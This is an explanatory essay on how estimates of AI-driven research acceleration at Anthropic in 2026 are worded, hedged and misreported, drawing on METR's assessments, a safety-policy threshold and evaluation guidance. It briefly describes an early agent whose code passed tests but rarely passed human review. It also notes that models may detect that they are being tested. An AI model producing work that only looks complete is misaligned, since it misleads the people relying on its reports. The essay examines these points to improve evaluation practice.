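Several multipliers for Anthropic were thus in circulation in 2026, each with a different estimand:

| Multiplier | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 12 | How much faster staff feel at their own work |
| 8 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| More than 2 | Researchers' effective output, from coding agents alone |
| About 2 | The pace at which models improve on well-specified tasks |

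The second and third come from Kwa (2026). Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa derives the third from the second with standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. A writer who says only that AI makes Anthropic "eight times faster" or "twice as fast" leaves out what readers most need to know, which is what has sped up.

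### A filing and a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, so the company also had to describe its acceleration in its own words. As Cotra summarizes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

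These statements don't all describe the same quantity. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers overall progress. The baselines also differ: METR used the average pace over a period, and the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose the old average was 15 points a year, the fastest sustained rate was 18, and the current pace is 29. The ratio is then 1.9 by METR's baseline and 1.6 by the policy's. Anthropic could still meet the threshold because the word "expects" calls for a forecast, not a measurement. A news report that Anthropic "has doubled its speed" would be a poor summary of the amended filing.

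### When careful wording says too little

Cautious language can also mislead. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

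Anthropic's sentence was probably true by its own best estimate, and a company that thinks its figure is too high has some reason to prefer "not yet 2" to "about 2". But "not yet 2" would also describe a factor of 1.2, so a reader would naturally conclude that the threshold was some way off, when the company's own estimate was just under it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have written, "We estimate that AI speeds up our research by a little under 2 times. The true figure is probably lower, but it may exceed 2."

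### Four common slips

**Reporting "no significant difference" as "no difference" is a mistake.** In Fiedler's test of AI judges, it would have led an evaluator to declare the wrong model the winner. An interval that includes zero usually includes other values too, and the sentence reporting the result should give them.

**"Not detected" becomes "absent".** Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of how its staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. If 19 people in a hypothetical survey answered no and one left the question blank, it would be true that nobody answered yes but false that all 20 answered no. METR avoided the reverse mistake of treating a poorly supported claim as false. It judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed, because of other evidence, that the risk was very low.

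Accounts of the November assessment shifted in a similar way. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, which is the result of a search. Mowshowitz also lists "no observed bottlenecks" among the conclusions, but writes near the top of the post that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way", which is a claim about whether bottlenecks exist. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

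**Writers drop "at least".** OpenAI's audit supports the claim that at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Without "at least", the figure implies that every task outside the audit is sound. METR's 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was also a minimum, and would read as a measurement without those words.

**A test result is reported as a general ability.** AP's summary sentence omits "well-specified tasks", the phrase that limits METR's claim to work with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR's progress report describes an early-2025 agent whose code, on a small set of real software tasks, often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. Passing the tests therefore usually did not mean that the agent had completed the task.

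### A percentile and the people behind it

The last of these mistakes is easy to make when comparing models with humans, and *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) shows how to avoid it. The paper turns a detective board game into a reasoning test with open-ended answers and checks its automated grader against human assessors. Its abstract reports that over nine months of 2025, AI models rose from the bottom quarter of "the human comparison group" to roughly the top 5%. It attributes about half of the rise to steady improvement and the rest to the arrival of reasoning models, and notes that the models did worse on the longer cases, of 1,900 to 4,000 words.

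The sentence specifies the period and the people, and it doesn't claim that AI reasons better than 95% of humanity. It could also include the uncertainty in the percentile, which is estimated from a sample of people. If a model scores higher than 38 of 40 randomly chosen players, it is in the top 5% of that group. But a model whose true rank among all such players was only the 85th percentile would still beat 38 or more of the 40 about 5% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that the model is at the 85th percentile or higher, with 95% confidence. This bound still ignores any uncertainty in the model's own score.

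### What "likely" means

METR wrote that Anthropic was "likely" improving its models twice as fast, and readers will attach different probabilities to that word. Some institutions publish a fixed scale to prevent this. The two best known are those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
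| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An event with a 60% probability is "likely" in an intelligence report but not in an IPCC climate report. At 85%, it is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in an IPCC report.

The need for such scales became clear in 1951, after American analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

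A published scale solves only part of the problem, because readers may not adopt it. Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people took "very likely", for example, to mean a lower probability than it should. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The lesson for AI evaluations is to put the number in the sentence itself, because people who repeat the claim are more likely to include the number than a definition from an appendix.

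METR's sentence needs a probability in place of "likely" and a range in place of "around twice". With invented figures, it could read "We think there is a 70% chance that the factor is between 1.6 and 2.5." If METR made many such judgments, readers could test its calibration by checking whether about 70% of those made with 70% confidence turn out to be right.

### What the guidance asks for

Journalists can't report an uncertainty interval if the source doesn't give one, and only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. In January 2026 NIST released a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, and one of its three main sections covers analysing and reporting results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are only beginning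 to emerge. The guide is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST expects it to help readers of their reports too.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Singapore's AI safety institute posted in July 2026, is more specific. It asks evaluators to:

- define what they are measuring before the test, including what the test leaves out, because this limits the claims they can make;
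- report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalent;
- document the metric and how they combined repeated attempts;
- adjust prompts and settings on different data from those behind the final score;
- report any sign that the model knew it was being tested, without treating the lack of such signs as proof that it didn't know.

It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and on draft reports of the results before testing a model. This helps with wording as well as statistics, because a team that has already written "the difference was X points (95% interval Y to Z)" has less freedom to choose a flattering verb after seeing the numbers.

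But the guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish a misleading summary. METR's estimate would fall largely outside both documents, because it combines benchmark scores with interviews, staffing data and judgment. Evaluators have to set their own standards for that kind of work.

### Do caveats bury the finding?

Only a few of the qualifications on METR's result change what a reader should believe, and these fit into a short passage: "METR judged that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence." The details of the difficulty scale can wait for a later page. People who write about research often complain that a fully qualified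 result is unreadable, and if every qualification gets equal space, readers may indeed remember nothing or assume that the researchers found nothing. But caveats don't have to hide the finding, since Lorica lists them and still calls the central result significant.

A safety rule with a threshold of 2 requires a company or regulator to make a yes-or-no decision, even when the estimate is a range of 1.3 to 3. They can state that decision separately from the estimate. Suppose METR's range were a 95% interval, with errors by a factor of 1.5 equally likely in either direction. A central estimate of 1.97 would then mean a 47% chance that the true figure exceeds 2, and an estimate of 2.03 would mean a 53% chance. Reporting only that the first is "below the threshold" and the second is "above" would hide how similar they are.

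A better rule sets in advance how probable a crossing must be before the company acts. If ignoring a real crossing would do four times as much harm as responding to a false one, the company should act whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Both estimates then lead to the same firm decision, without requiring the factor to be known to two decimal places.
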